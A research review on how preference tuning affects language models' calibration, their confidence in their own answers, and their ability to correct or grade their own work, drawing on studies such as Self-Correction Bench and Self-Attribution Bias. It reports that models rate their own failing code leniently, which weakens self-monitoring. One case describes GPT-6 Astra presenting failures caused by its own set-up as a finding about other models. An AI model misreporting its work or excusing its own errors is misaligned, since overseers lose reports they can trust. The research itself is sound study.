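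Part of that increase arises because the tuned models were more confident in all their answers, including the right ones. The share of near-certain answers (those with confidence above 95%) that were wrong is more informative. By the published counts, it was 3% to 4% for the base models, which is consistent with their stated confidence, and 11% to 26% for the tuned models. The tuned models also got 8 to 11 percentage points fewer questions right, so better answers can't explain their greater confidence.

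Huang and colleagues also tested three of the tuned models without the chat format, and they conclude that the training accounts for most of the increase. Their counts support this only if the increases are compared as ratios. The base Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors, while the tuned model made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 on plain text, so about half of the additional errors remained without the format. About a third remained for Qwen3 8B, and only 15% for Llama 3 8B. The format mattered much more here than on MMLU, perhaps because the models were writing free answers instead of choosing a letter. But in both studies tuned models were worse calibrated than base models on identical plain text, so the format can't be the whole cause.

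The tuned models in both studies had gone through SFT as well as preference tuning, so SFT could also explain the difference. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points towards preference tuning, since a Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and an SFT-only version were better calibrated. That would fit with reward models giving higher scores to answers that state confidence, but results from one base model and its tuned versions are weak evidence. A later section compares the training stages.

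### The same answer in two different turns

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether tuned models are overconfident about answers in general or especially confident about their own. They gave the models a question and an answer in the chat format, with the answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how confident they were in the answer. The table shows how many percentage points more confidence an answer received in the assistant's turn than in the user's message. The first four rows are averages for the six open models.

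| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without answer options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. On MMLU, all six models showed it with all three methods, and every difference was statistically significant. Its size varied widely by model and method. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentage was only 1.5 points higher for answers in its own turn, while Qwen3 30B's confidence was 46 points higher when it chose a phrase to express it. On GSM8K, Qwen3 30B showed almost no bias in its stated confidence.

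The set-up has some weaknesses. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers put every option into the assistant's turn, so three-quarters of the model's supposed answers were wrong, and many were answers it would never have given. The bias also appears in the open-ended tests, which are closer to real use. Another weakness is that the wording changed with the position of the answer. In the prompts for stated confidence, the user asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so some of the difference could come from the word "your".

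A gap between the two conditions also doesn't show whether the models trust their own answers too much or distrust answers in a user's message. The results for tuned models on plain text, where the answer is attributed to nobody, offer a rough baseline. With P(True), the average calibration error was 0.272 on plain text, 0.288 with the answer in the model's own turn and 0.190 with the answer in the user's, so most of the gap comes from the user's side. The user's side also accounts for about 67% of the gap with stated percentages and 81% with stated phrases. Calibration error is only a stand-in for confidence, and the plain-text prompt differs in other ways, but these figures suggest that much of the "ownership bias" is extra doubt about answers in the user's message.

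A tuned model assessing its own answer in the chat format is only somewhat worse calibrated than the same model on plain text. The chat format looks bad because moving the answer into the user's message improves calibration so much. With stated phrases, the move reduced the average error to 0.240, well below the base models' 0.340. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as a remedy because it needs no retraining.

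Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report separate AUROCs for answers in the user's message and answers in the assistant's turn, so it is unclear whether the models also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in their own turn. Across the six models, some wrong answers that received almost no confidence in the user's message received up to 60% in the assistant's turn. This would make wrong answers harder to detect if right answers gained less confidence, but the bias could also be a uniform shift towards approval.

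Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, avoid both the planted answers and the comparison with a user. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, recorded the probability of its choice, and then asked again. The second prompt showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. When the model received no other information, its confidence in its first choice was almost perfectly calibrated if the answer was hidden, and about 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible. The visible answer added no new information, since the model had just produced it. Showing Gemma its own answer therefore raises its confidence, apart from any effect of doubt about users.

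The source of the answer also mattered. In the main experiment, which included rounds with advice from a supposed second model, Gemma changed its mind 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32% of the time when it could not. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another language model, the rates were almost equal, at 33% and 31%, so Gemma wasn't just sticking to whatever answer it could see. Kumaran and colleagues measured changes of mind in this experiment and do not report whether the increase in confidence also disappeared.

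### Deference and the missing base models

All six open models and GPT-5.2 were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's message. If tuned models simply deferred to users, the reverse should be true. Kumaran and colleagues likewise argue that pure sycophancy can't explain why a model becomes more confident when shown its own answer.

The experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues rules out a general tendency to trust whatever the user's turn contains, but it doesn't test deference to a user's opinion. In their prompts, the user never claims to believe the answer. The message only introduces a multiple-choice question "(with answer)" and asks how likely the answer is to be right. The same models might still defer to a user who says "I think it's B".

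It also doesn't show that tuning created the ownership bias, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the test only on tuned models. Their results for base models have no entry for the position of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest studying models without RLHF in future work.

Researchers could test whether a base model is more confident in its own answers, but the result would be hard to interpret. They could give the model a plain transcript with speaker labels and compare its confidence when the answer appears under "Assistant" and under "User". A base model predicts both speakers' lines and has no obvious reason to treat either speaker as itself. Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish text they wrote from text someone else supplied. If a base model were more confident in the assistant's answer, the reason might be that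 assistants in its training data are usually right.

Some evidence suggests that tuned models can recognise their own writing and base models cannot. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed models a text and asked whether they had written it. The tuned Llama 3 8B distinguished its own texts from human ones better than chance on three of four datasets, with 57% to 66% correct. The base version was within two points of 50% on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery think the tuned model learned to recognise its style from seeing its own output during post-training. If the ownership bias depends on such recognition, base models should not have it. But the answer "B" has no style to recognise, so on multiple-choice questions the bias must come from the turn markers or the wording of the question.

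Base models may still favour their own answers based on content alone. Kadavath and colleagues note that models tend to find their own samples more plausible. Tuning could also make a model's confidence depend on whose turn the answer appears in. To measure the two effects separately, an experiment would need to vary both the true author and the labelled author, in base and tuned models.

### More confident in failing programs

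After tuning, a model can be more confident in its wrong answers and also better at ranking them below correct ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found both patterns when they compared two base models with their tuned versions on MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory programming problems. They checked each program by running tests and measured the model's confidence as the average probability of the program's tokens.

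Tuning raised both models' confidence in their failing programs. OpenCoder's average rose from 0.869 to 0.922. Its confidence in working programs rose by a similar amount, so confidence distinguished working from failing programs about as well as before. AUROC went from 0.523 to 0.509, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.091 to 0.065. Before tuning, DeepSeekCoder tended to have higher confidence in its failing programs than in its working ones, with an AUROC of 0.439. After tuning, its confidence in failing programs was higher still, but its AUROC rose to 0.565, with an interval for the change of 0.045 to 0.209.

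AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can become more confident in failing programs while also separating them better from working ones. An invented example with two failing and two working programs shows how this can happen.

| | Confidence in failing programs | Confidence in working programs | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 86%, 88% | 85%, 87% | 0.25 |
| After tuning | 91%, 93% | 92%, 94% | 0.75 |

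Each failing program gains 5 points, which makes the model more overconfident about its failures. Each working program gains 7, enough to move it past one of the failing programs. The working program scores higher in one of the four possible pairs of a working and a failing program before tuning, and in three afterwards.

OpenCoder's result is closer to a uniform shift, in which tuning raises confidence without making the model worse at telling working programs from failing ones. However, it had little ability to tell them apart in the first place. After tuning, its average confidence was 0.924 for working programs and 0.922 for failing ones. DeepSeekCoder improved, but its AUROC of 0.565 is only slightly better than guessing.

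Average token probability is a weak form of self-assessment, especially for code. Most tokens in a program are almost fully predictable from the ones before, so one fatal mistake barely affects the average. In an example from Rathnasuriya and Yang, CodeLlama wrote a program that should have compared every pair of numbers in a list but compared only neighbours, and its confidence was about the same as for a correct program. The model might still identify the error if someone asked it whether the program was right.

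These results also show the limits of rescaling, which worked well for Kadavath and colleagues. Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted a curve that converts the tuned models' confidence into an estimated chance of passing the tests. For OpenCoder, this improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.205. But 71% of its programs passed, and giving every program a 71% chance would also score 0.205. Rescaling can correct overconfidence, but it can't separate good answers from bad ones if the original confidence scores don't.

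On factual questions, tuning seems to have made it harder to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning, to predict whether the model was right. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance. When the tuned models were confidently wrong, they repeated the same false answer across most of the samples in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy is therefore almost useless for checking tuned models, though they may still contain information about whether they are right. Sharper probabilities make samples agree more often, which can leave little disagreement to measure. Sampling at a different temperature might make semantic entropy more useful.

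Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in the models' internal activations. They recorded base models' activations while the models stated high or low confidence, and took the average difference as a "confidence direction". Adding or subtracting this direction in the tuned versions changed their stated confidence. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence averaged 88% without intervention, 11% with the direction subtracted, and 96% with it added. Miao and Ungar think tuned models are overconfident because their stated confidence doesn't reflect a signal that is still present inside them.

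The transfer shows that base and tuned models represent stated confidence in a similar way. It is weaker evidence that the tuned model still represents how likely it is to be wrong, because the direction Miao and Ungar transferred was the one for stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, they found a separate direction that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, and it was almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence. So, at least in Qwen, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal information about its accuracy existed before tuning, which fits with the base models' poor stated percentages on MMLU.

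## Do models overlook faults in their own text that they find in a user's?

Tuned models often fail to correct an error in their own turn that they would correct in a user's message. The ownership bias in the previous section concerned confidence, and an overconfident model might still correct its mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how often models do so. Across 14 chat models, the final answer was right about two-thirds less often, on average, when a wrong answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same wrong answer appeared in the user's message. The gap seems to depend on whether the error is planted or the model's own, and on whether the prompt asks for a correction or a grade. All the experiments in this section use tuned models, so they can measure leniency but can't show whether preference tuning causes it.

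### The same error in two places

Tsui tests models on the same error in their own text and in a user's. For the question 1 + 1, Tsui tests the first case by writing "The answer is 3." into the assistant's turn and letting the model continue from there. For the second, Tsui puts the same words after the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn without adding anything in the first case, but corrects the answer to 2 in the second.

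The benchmark has three sets of wrong answers. SCLI5 (short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5") consists of trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each worked solution to a set of school maths problems. PRM800K-SC uses harder maths, with real mistakes that another language model had made. A model passes an item if it reaches the right final answer despite the error, and Tsui defines the blind spot as

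blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in the model's turn) / P(right | error in the user's turn)

A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers from errors in its own turn as often as from errors in the user's, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own turn. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached the right answer on 65.2% of GSM8K-SC problems when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in the model's, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.97. A lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain this gap, because the model could fix most of these errors when a user made them.

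The table shows the share of final answers that were correct, averaged across the 14 models. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Set | Items | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62% | 20% | 50% |

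The average blind spot across all models and sets is 64.5%. Tsui found a similar blind spot in four models on logic puzzles and object tracking (62.8%), and smaller ones in two of Anthropic's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%).

Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes. Its direction is fairly consistent, but its magnitude varies. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3 14B, with reasoning mode off, corrected about 1 of 286. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also make a small gap look large. Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 0.89 on PRM800K-SC, close to its 0.97 on GSM8K-SC, but the underlying gaps are 16 and 63 percentage points.

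### Does it help to ask?

Some of the blind spot could be a habit of stopping, which is different from approving of an answer when asked about it. Chat models learn from finished answers, which usually stop after a line like "The answer is 3." When the error is in the model's own turn, nobody asks the model to check it, so a model that stops there has expressed no opinion of its work. A false statement in the user's message practically calls for a response.

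*The Self-Correction Illusion* reduces this problem by asking for a check in every condition. The researchers planted a false intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. They counted a success only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

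Asking a model directly to criticize its own text does not close the gap. When Llama 3.3 70B was only asked for an audit, it rejected none of 30 false claims about arithmetic. It rejected 60% when the claim also appeared in a user message and 87% when it appeared in the memory block. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93% with either placement. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the two placements produced a statistically significant increase in rejections.

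Little of the increase comes from repetition drawing attention to the claim. When the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B rejected it only 7 percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. Setting the repeated claim apart with unlabelled tags raised the rejection rate from 17% to 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. When the prompt instead gave a general warning that Qwen's earlier thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3%.

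The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false claim. Moving the claim to another role had no significant effect on the accuracy of final answers, although 30 problems per setting would be too few to detect a modest effect. So in some cases where a model seems to have missed its error, it has recalculated correctly without flagging the earlier figure as wrong. This matters for written self-critique because a user who sees no objection will assume that the text had no errors.

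Silence explains only part of the result. In another experiment, the researchers planted false claims in problems that Qwen had originally solved. When the claim was in its own reasoning, Qwen adopted it in the final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the claim came from an outside role. The main experiment used only problems where the model had already failed to correct the claim unprompted, so its low starting rates overstate how often models miss such errors in general.

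### How rare are corrections in training data?

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the lack of corrections in the example answers used for training, which is one of the rival accounts described earlier. Tsui counted seven correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in published training sets. In five sets of ordinary assistant answers, the median example contained none and the 95th-percentile example contained one. In two large sets of answers written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170.

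Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, which accounts for some of that difference. "But" and "However" also don't always introduce a correction, so the ordinary sets probably contain even fewer self-corrections than the counts indicate.

Tsui groups all five ordinary datasets under supervised fine-tuning, though one of them, UltraFeedback, is better known as a source of preference data, with several AI-rated answers to each prompt. If corrections are rare in both preferred and rejected answers, preference tuning has few opportunities to reward or penalise them directly. It could still reward a polished style that makes corrections less likely. Tsui suggests that human preferences favour polished, error-free answers, but the count of corrections can't test this because it doesn't compare preferred answers with rejected ones.

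To test whether missing corrections were the cause, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces, fewer than 2% of them on maths.

| Set | Model's turn, before | Model's turn, after | User's turn, before | User's turn, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCLI5 | 14% | 62% | 80% | 68% | 83% | 9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 2% | 36% | 65% | 56% | 97% | 35% |
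| PRM800K-SC | 2% | 23% | 18% | 30% | 89% | 21% |

The average blind spot fell by 76%. On two of the sets, the model also became worse at correcting users' errors, which shrinks the blind spot even if self-correction doesn't improve. But this contributed little to the drop. If performance on users' errors had stayed the same, the blind spots on those sets would still have fallen to 22% and 44%. The traces were rarely about maths, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematics.

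This shows that examples of correction can reduce the blind spot, but not that a lack of them caused it. The blind spot could have come from pretraining, and 5,306 examples could still reduce it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes that it comes from the way the attention mechanism carries an error forward as the model generates text. If so, base models should have a blind spot too.

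### One word, or one direction

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but needed a cue to do so.

It is less clear whether "Wait" makes a model a better critic, because every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. In ordinary text, "Wait" often comes just before someone notices a mistake, so the word could make a model more willing to retract anything, including right answers. A model has to find the right answer to pass, so indiscriminate retraction wouldn't be enough, but the benchmark still can't distinguish a better ability to detect errors from a greater willingness to object. The main tests in *The Self-Correction Illusion* have the same limitation, since every planted claim is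 false.

Tsui also searched the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token, for the cause of the blind spot. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two is a "conversational-role direction". Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model processes its own turn should make its activations more like those for a user's text.

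On GSM8K-SC, this raised Llama's share of right answers from 1.9% to 25.8% at a strength of 3 and to 31.4% at a strength of 5. Random changes of the same size left it between 1.9% and 2.8%, and pushing in the opposite direction cut it to almost zero. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 19% to 31% and then 61%. A direction calculated from the school maths problems also worked on the harder ones, which suggests that it represents the speaker's role rather than the problem's content.

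Steering closed less than half of Llama's gap, so the role direction explains only part of it. "Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. It moved the models' activations along the role direction only as far as steering at a strength of 0.09 would in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, far too little to account for its effect. Tsui also points out that an error in the user's turn differs in position as well as role, because a turn boundary separates it from the model's reply. The direction may therefore combine information about who wrote the text with information about whether that message has ended and the model's reply has begun.

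### What "base model" means in these results

None of the 14 models in Tsui's main test is a base model in the usual sense, so the 64.5% figure measures the blind spot in tuned models and doesn't show how much larger or smaller it was before tuning. Tsui's tables do compare several models with a "base model", but the term there mostly means a chat model, or a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. In the fine-tuning experiment, it means Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through SFT and preference tuning.

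A comparison of two models built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning. The Instruct version had preference tuning, while DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B only to imitate reasoning traces. The Instruct version's blind spots were 83% on SCLI5, 97% on GSM8K-SC and 89% on PRM800K-SC, compared with 49%, 13% and 0.5% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But the two models also learned from very different example answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the examples.

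DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model. After training on the same kind of traces, its average blind spot was about 1%, down from 49%. Whatever earlier stages had contributed to the blind spot, more imitation was enough to remove most of it. (Reinforcement learning aimed at self-correction comes up in a later section.)

### Errors the models really made

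Planted errors let Tsui compare the same text in two positions, but models may correct them more easily than their own errors. In a separate test, Tsui collected wrong answers that three small chat models had given to maths and factual questions, then showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 9.9% of its own errors on one collection of maths problems, compared with 65% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC.

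The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because the models had left these errors uncorrected when they first answered. The success rate in the model's own turn is therefore zero by definition, and any success in the user's turn would give a blind spot of 100%. Tsui instead treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model could have caught but didn't. Even that bound may be too high, since a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds by luck, whether or not the model recognises what was wrong with the first.

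For the other 89% to 96%, the test can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and doesn't use it. Difficulty clearly accounts for some of the failures. When the two hardest sources of maths problems are excluded, the three models' success rates rise from 6–10% to 10–13%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the most accurate of three models, a DeepSeek model that got 94% of problems right, fixed the smallest share of its errors (17%). This is probably because the few problems a strong model gets wrong are hard ones.

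That work also measures error detection and correction separately. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors but corrected only 27%. A Claude model detected 10% and corrected 29%, presumably because it sometimes solved the problem on a second attempt without identifying the mistake. Tsui's score counts correct final answers, so a model could detect all its errors and still score poorly.

The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many of its own mistakes a model could fix if they appeared in a user's message. On hard questions, small models fail to correct most real errors, whether the errors are in their own output or in a user's message.

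### Grading finished code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade their own work instead of correcting it. The models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, then rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests determined which patches worked. The researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, to get many plausible failures.

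The experiment compared three formats. In the fresh-context format, the patch appears in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones.

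| Format | Model rates its own patches | A different model rates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model these numbers describe. A figure caption says that GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches for comparison, but the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor. The caption fits the numbers better. If the caption is right, the two columns differ both in which model rated the patches and in whether that model wrote them. The first column is then the cleaner comparison, because one model rates the same kind of work in three formats.

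In that column, GPT-5 rates a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs in a fresh context, and in 11 of 100 when it rates the patch in the same turn. Under the bell-curve assumptions from earlier, d′ falls from about 3.3 to 1.7. These results bear on whether models only trust answers in their own turn more or also become worse at telling right from wrong, which the multiple-choice experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left open. GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches considerably and those of working patches much less. If it had raised them all by the same amount, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.99.

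The rating scale may exaggerate the loss. A working patch rated 9 out of 10 can rise by only one point, while a failing patch rated 3 can rise by seven. If approval increases generally, some working and failing patches will tie at the top of the scale. Ties lower the AUROC even if the model would still rate the working patch slightly higher on a scale with more room at the top. They also make bad patches harder to pick out for anyone who relies on the ratings.

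Models inflated their ratings most when the code was their own. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch into the rater's earlier turn, the effect was much weaker and often disappeared. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch made little difference, and average ratings were usually within half a point of each other whichever author the prompt named. Those ratings were of security risk, on which models were also more lenient towards their own work than in a fresh context.

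The assistant's label alone had little effect on these code ratings, although it had a large effect in Tsui's test and in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. Differences in the prompts may explain this. In those two tests, the model had to find the error in its own text, and moving the error to another role made it easier to single out. Khullar and colleagues directed the model to the patch and asked for a numerical rating, so the role label may have mattered less. The remaining effect could depend on the model recognising its own work. That would fit G. and Lindsey's earlier finding that a tuned Llama model processes its own responses differently from other models' responses, even when both carry the assistant's label.

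This also affects how developers should test a model that reviews its own code, because testing on a fixed set of patches from other sources would have suggested an AUROC of 0.99 in every format and missed the problem. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new context before asking for a judgement. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes the same remedy on the hypothesis that a fresh session removes the blind spot, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

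### Why reasoning helps in one test and not the other

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, and some did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's. Qwen3 14B makes a good comparison because it has the same weights, and so the same knowledge, with its reasoning mode on or off. When the errors were in its own turn, it reached the right answer 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the 12% to 87%.

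Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning before it rated the harmfulness of its code. Higher token limits did not consistently reduce its leniency towards its own work.

Continuing a solution and grading a finished one may be different skills, though neither study tests this interpretation. Reasoning traces contain many places where the writer doubts a step and tries something else, so a model trained on them learns to carry on after finding an error in its own working. When the model grades a finished patch, it has to judge work it has already submitted. Reasoning traces may contain fewer examples of a writer honestly giving its own final answer a low mark. The model could then use extra reasoning to explain why the patch should work.

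The kind of error might instead explain these results. Tsui planted errors that the models would mostly not have made, while Khullar and colleagues used the models' own failures, which might be harder to see. But a fresh context raised the AUROC to 0.99, so GPT-5 could recognise its failing patches, and difficulty alone can't explain why it rated them generously in other contexts.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* fits the rival explanation somewhat better. It asks models for an audit, which is closer to grading than Tsui's open turn, yet reasoning models still did fairly well when the error was in their own reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% of the false claims, and DeepSeek-R1, in a small check, rejected all of them. These errors were also planted. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a reasoning model its own failing patches and asking it to keep working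 in one condition and to assign a grade in another.

### Current models at real work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The result doesn't show how the models would have judged their own work.

A researcher could ask a model to compare its own draft with a person's, which would be closer to everyday use than a planted sum. But the model would be judging two different texts, whereas Tsui and Khullar and colleagues held the text constant and changed where it appeared. If the model preferred its own draft, it might be lenient about faults it could detect, or it might have poor taste and not identify them as faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart from an earlier round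 of Epoch's tests that Claude Fable 5.1 had cluttered with information, where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. A model that prefers more information would choose the cluttered chart whoever had drawn it.

Another case from that round looks more like a failure of self-criticism. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

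## Are tuned models' written critiques gentler than base models'?

We found no study that compares base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model on how many faults they name in their own answers, or how serious they make those faults sound. The closest evidence comes mostly from tuned models, which overrate their own work when they critique it, and praise or fault a user's work depending on what the user seems to think of it. Neither finding shows that base models would be harsher.

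Even a direct comparison would need careful interpretation, because a model may name few faults when its answer has few, when it fails to detect them, or when it detects them but leaves them out.

### Detecting a flaw without naming it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how far a model's written critiques fall short of the flaws it can detect. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train language models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write a critique of it. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. They trained each model on all the tasks together, so any knowledge it used to write a summary should also be available when it writes a critique.

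A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the three abilities were compared on one scale, the quality of the answer each method picked.

| Ability | How the method picks an answer |
| --- | --- |
| Generation (G) | At random |
| Discrimination (D) | The model picks the answer it considers less likely to have a flaw |
| Critique (C) | The model writes a critique of each answer, people decide which critiques are valid and how serious they are, and the answer with the less serious critique wins |

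The differences in average quality give three gaps:

GD = D − G

GC = C − G

CD = D − C

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are flawless, so a random pick is flawless 60% of the time. A perfect judge choosing between two answers would pick a flawless one 84% of the time, since both are flawed 16% of the time. If choosing by the model's verdicts yields a flawless answer 75% of the time and choosing by its critiques does so 68% of the time, GD is 15 points (75 − 60), GC is 8 (68 − 60) and CD is 7 (75 − 68). CD comes from flaws that influence the model's verdicts but don't come across in its critiques.

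In the experiments, GD and GC were positive whenever the models could do the task at all, so both verdicts and critiques helped to pick better answers. CD was positive for summaries, where it was about the same for small and large models. It was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

Reluctance learned from preference tuning can't explain the positive gaps, because these models had only supervised fine-tuning and had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect. Some of the gap may come from cues other than specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the writing style of a labeler whose summaries are often flawed, and mark a summary down without knowing what is wrong with it. The method is also biased in the other direction, because people discard invalid critiques but don't filter the model's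 verdicts.

A chat model that passes over a flaw it can detect may therefore be doing what SFT models already do. It would be reasonable to blame preference tuning if CD widened between the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned one while D stayed about the same. Saunders and colleagues did not run that comparison, but they did compare their SFT model's critiques with those of a model trained from the same pretrained model in the style of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with preference tuning. On answers with known flaws, people found the SFT model's critiques helpful more often. However, only the SFT model had been trained on human-written critiques, which could explain the difference, and Saunders and colleagues were surprised at how helpful the InstructGPT-style critiques were. The result is also weak evidence about gentleness, because it measures how helpful the critiques were rather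 than how severe.

"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" shows how hard it is to count missed faults. Working alone, labelers criticised 54% of the model's summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With the model's critiques, they found faults in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Most of the extra faults seem to have been real. When labelers checked deliberately misleading summaries, the model's help raised the share of planted flaws they found from 27% to 45%, while the share of their criticisms that were valid barely changed (73% without help, 71% with it). A critic might therefore look thorough when compared with unaided people but lenient when compared with assisted ones. Unaided raters may also unintentionally favour lenient critiques, because a rater who hasn't noticed a flaw could well prefer the critique that doesn't mention it.

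### Can models pick out their own best answer?

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test, much like the GD gap, that included base models. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then, with a few worked examples in the prompt, chose the best one. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the chosen answer was right than one picked at random from the same set. TriviaQA is a dataset of trivia questions.

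| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.6 | −2.8 | −16.9 | −0.1 | −4.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | −5.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.2 | −5.9 | 3.2 | −1.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.6 | 1.0 | −2.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −1.1 |

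Most of the numbers are close to zero, so neither kind of model was much good at picking out its best answer. Tuning had no consistent effect. If we add a fourth test, in which GPT-4 marked answers to open-ended requests, the tuned version did worse than the base version in 12 of 20 comparisons, better in 7 and the same in one. The tie may come from a copying error, because the base and tuned Llama 3 70B have identical TriviaQA scores for both random and chosen answers.

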